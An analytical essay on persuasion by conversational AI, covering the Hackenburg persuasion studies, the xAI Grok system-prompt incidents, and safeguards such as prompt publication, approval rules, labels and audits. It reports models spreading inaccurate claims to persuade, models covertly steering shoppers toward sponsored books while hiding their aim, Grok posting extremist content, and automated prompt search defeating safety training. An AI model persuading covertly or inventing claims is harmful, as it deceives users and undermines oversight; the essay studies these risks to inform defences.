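In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 adults in the UK. In each conversation, a model argued for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

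Each model received one of eight prompts. The simplest, which only instructed the model to be as persuasive as it could, shifted opinion by 8.34 points. The most effective, which asked for facts and evidence, shifted it by 10.60 points, or 27% more. Prompts for moral reframing, which means arguing from the listener's own values, shifted opinion less than the simplest prompt.

The team also trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change the listener's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the program sent the one with the highest prediction. The table compares the gains, and its starting points come from the version Hackenburg and colleagues prepared for the journal *Science*.

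| Change | Gain, in points | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for facts, all models | 2.29 | 8.34 |
| Reward model, open models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, frontier models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 | 8.5 |

For someone using a frontier model, a better prompt therefore seems to help more than this kind of extra training, though the prompt's gain is an average over all the models. The abstract's maximum gain of 51% from training probably refers to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model whose effect rose from about 6 to 9 points with the reward model. The developer's own training can matter even more, since two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.50 points.

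The prompt that asked for facts also made the models less accurate. With this prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, a conversation had about 22 checkable claims, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

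The inaccurate claims were probably a by-product of asking for many facts. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to invent information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, which took part in the research, suggests that a model producing more and more facts may run out of reliable ones. So someone steering a model can spread false claims with a prompt that asks only for facts and evidence.

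A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), used the same strategy with newer models. The models beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. When the researchers limited a model to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Listeners were poor judges of accuracy, since the share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their impression that the other side had lied or made things up.

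In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6, prompted to explain what donations achieve, persuaded people to give Save the Children 14.7 pence more out of a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did. A fraudulent charity could use almost the same prompt to solicit donations.

Among people the team contacted again after five to ten months, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An operator whose users return every day could repeat the message, but these experiments didn't test repeated messages.

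In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) studied repeated use with 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. For some of them, the system prompt contained a summary of a personal questionnaire or of their earlier conversations. How close participants felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it changed mainly through repeated use, with or without personalisation, but personalisation affected some attitudes to seeking advice and sharing information. The chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone, so the study can't show how much influence a chatbot prompted to persuade would gain over five days.

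### What training and monitoring can stop

Training can make a model refuse to help with a bomb, but a model that refused to sell books or argue for a tax policy would be useless to honest shops and campaigners. All five models in the book experiment steered customers when told to, and the steering was harder to detect when they were told to hide it. Researchers and attackers have also used automated prompt search to defeat safety training, so a model that refuses a harmful request in plain wording may still comply with a prompt found by search.

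Refusals also give power to the company that provides the model. Hackenburg and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that a provider could influence a political contest by deciding which positions its models will argue for.

Providers can also monitor how customers use the models they host. OpenAI's usage policies restrict disinformation and fake engagement, according to *How Far Did They Go* (2026), a study of covert persuasion by models in a discontinued field experiment. The study also cites threat reports about campaigns that used models to write comments and invent people. Some of these campaigns never found an audience. The reports show that investigators catch some campaigns, but not what share they miss.

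Providers don't monitor open models that people run on their own computers. In the 2025 experiments, Llama 3.1 8B with the reward model was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A steerer can therefore get much of the persuasive effect from a small open model, without a provider monitoring its use.

The second premise is also weak because access to a model doesn't provide an audience. The persuasive conversations in the 2026 study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the participants were paid. Few strangers would give a campaign's chatbot that much time. A company with a popular chatbot already has an audience, and if it also supplies the model, no separate provider monitors its prompt.

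### The changes to Grok's prompt

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers public posts on the social network X, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes the company's explanation that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed xAI's normal review.

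The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) dates the change to the early hours of 14 May. It also reports that xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, when Grok briefly censored responses about Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation.

After the May incident, xAI reversed the change and began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI also promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a 24-hour team to watch for bad answers that automated systems miss.

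Users noticed this change because Grok raised the subject in unrelated conversations and told some of them that its creators had instructed it to. A subtler instruction, like the one in the book experiment, could have stayed in place much longer.

By xAI's account, the July episode had a different cause. An update on 7 July accidentally restored a set of old instructions. They stayed active for 16 hours, and Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI ran experiments on the prompt to find the lines responsible, and blamed three:

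- one told Grok to be blunt and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct;
- another told it to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its reply;
- the third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging.

These lines led Grok to follow the earlier posts in a thread, including extremist ones, even when doing so conflicted with its core values. The company removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new prompt. If this explanation is correct, nobody intended the result. But someone who knew the effect of the second and third lines could have added them on purpose, and a reviewer could easily have approved them.

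### Publishing and approving prompts

Publishing a prompt helps only if the published text matches the prompt in use. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, found that the line about political correctness was missing from the prompt history xAI had published. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes into use.

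The cause of a problem may also be missing from the published prompt. Willison quotes xAI's explanation of another fault, in which Grok 4, when asked "What do you think?", searched for Musk's or the company's views. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and should align itself with the company. That reasoning would not have appeared in the prompt. xAI added a line requiring independent analysis and published the change.

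The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared companies in July 2025 and found that few published their system prompts. Anthropic had published the prompts for its web and mobile apps since August 2024, but left out the tool descriptions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published none for their frontier systems. The prompts a developer publishes this way also cover only its own apps, not the system prompt that a shop writes when it builds an assistant on a commercial model.

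An approval rule requires a second person to accept each edit, and a change log records who made it and when. These measures address what xAI says happened in May, provided that nobody can bypass them. They work less well for prompts found by automated search. An approver can't tell what "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly" is for, and the log shows which word changed but not what effect the change had. An operator could reject any prompt whose author can't explain it, but would lose some accuracy.

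An approver can at least question advice that is readable. For example, an instruction to mention the weaknesses of rival products would stand out. But the request for facts and the lines in Grok's prompt show that the effects of a readable instruction can be hard to foresee, so an approver should compare outputs from the old and new prompts before accepting a change. Akbulut and colleagues ran a similar check in a pilot with 119 people. They read the conversations, found that the model sometimes heightened the emotional content, and changed its instructions before the main study.

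With an advisor, there is no fixed prompt to approve, so the approval rule has to cover changes to the advisor and its scoring function.

### Labels, counter-prompts and audits

OpenAI's usage policies require disclosure when people are interacting with an automated system. Disclosure lets users know they are talking to a machine, but not what its operator wants. Research cited in the 2026 persuasion study found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

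Online shops often label paid placements as sponsored. In the book experiment, the share of sponsored choices was 55.5% with such labels and an advance warning, compared with 61.2% without them. Given the standard errors, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 percentage points to a rise of 1, and the two groups took part a few weeks apart. The labels and warning may help somewhat, but even a 12-point fall would leave the share at more than twice the 22.4% found with the search page.

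Users can also write their own prompts. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a thirty-token user request removed the effect of sponsored recommendations in all 12 models it tested, except when the sponsored products were harmful. A table may help because it makes the model describe every product in the same way. But people have to think of asking for one, and only 14.6% of the participants in the book experiment noticed any bias when the model hid its aim.

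Software that detects hidden advertising can miss more of it when newer models write the advertisements. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026), one detector missed 119 of 1,904 advertisements in a reference set. It missed 549 of 1,904 when newer models wrote covert advertisements that appealed to emotion.

Salvi and colleagues propose independent audits of system prompts and model behaviour. By comparing thousands of conversations, an auditor can find a bias too small for any single customer to notice. Even when the models in their experiment hid their aim, they wrote an average of 29 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. With access to a shop's assistant, an auditor could change which products count as sponsored and see whether the recommendations change too. This would work even if the prompt were unreadable, but the auditor would need the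 operator's cooperation or the legal power to demand access.
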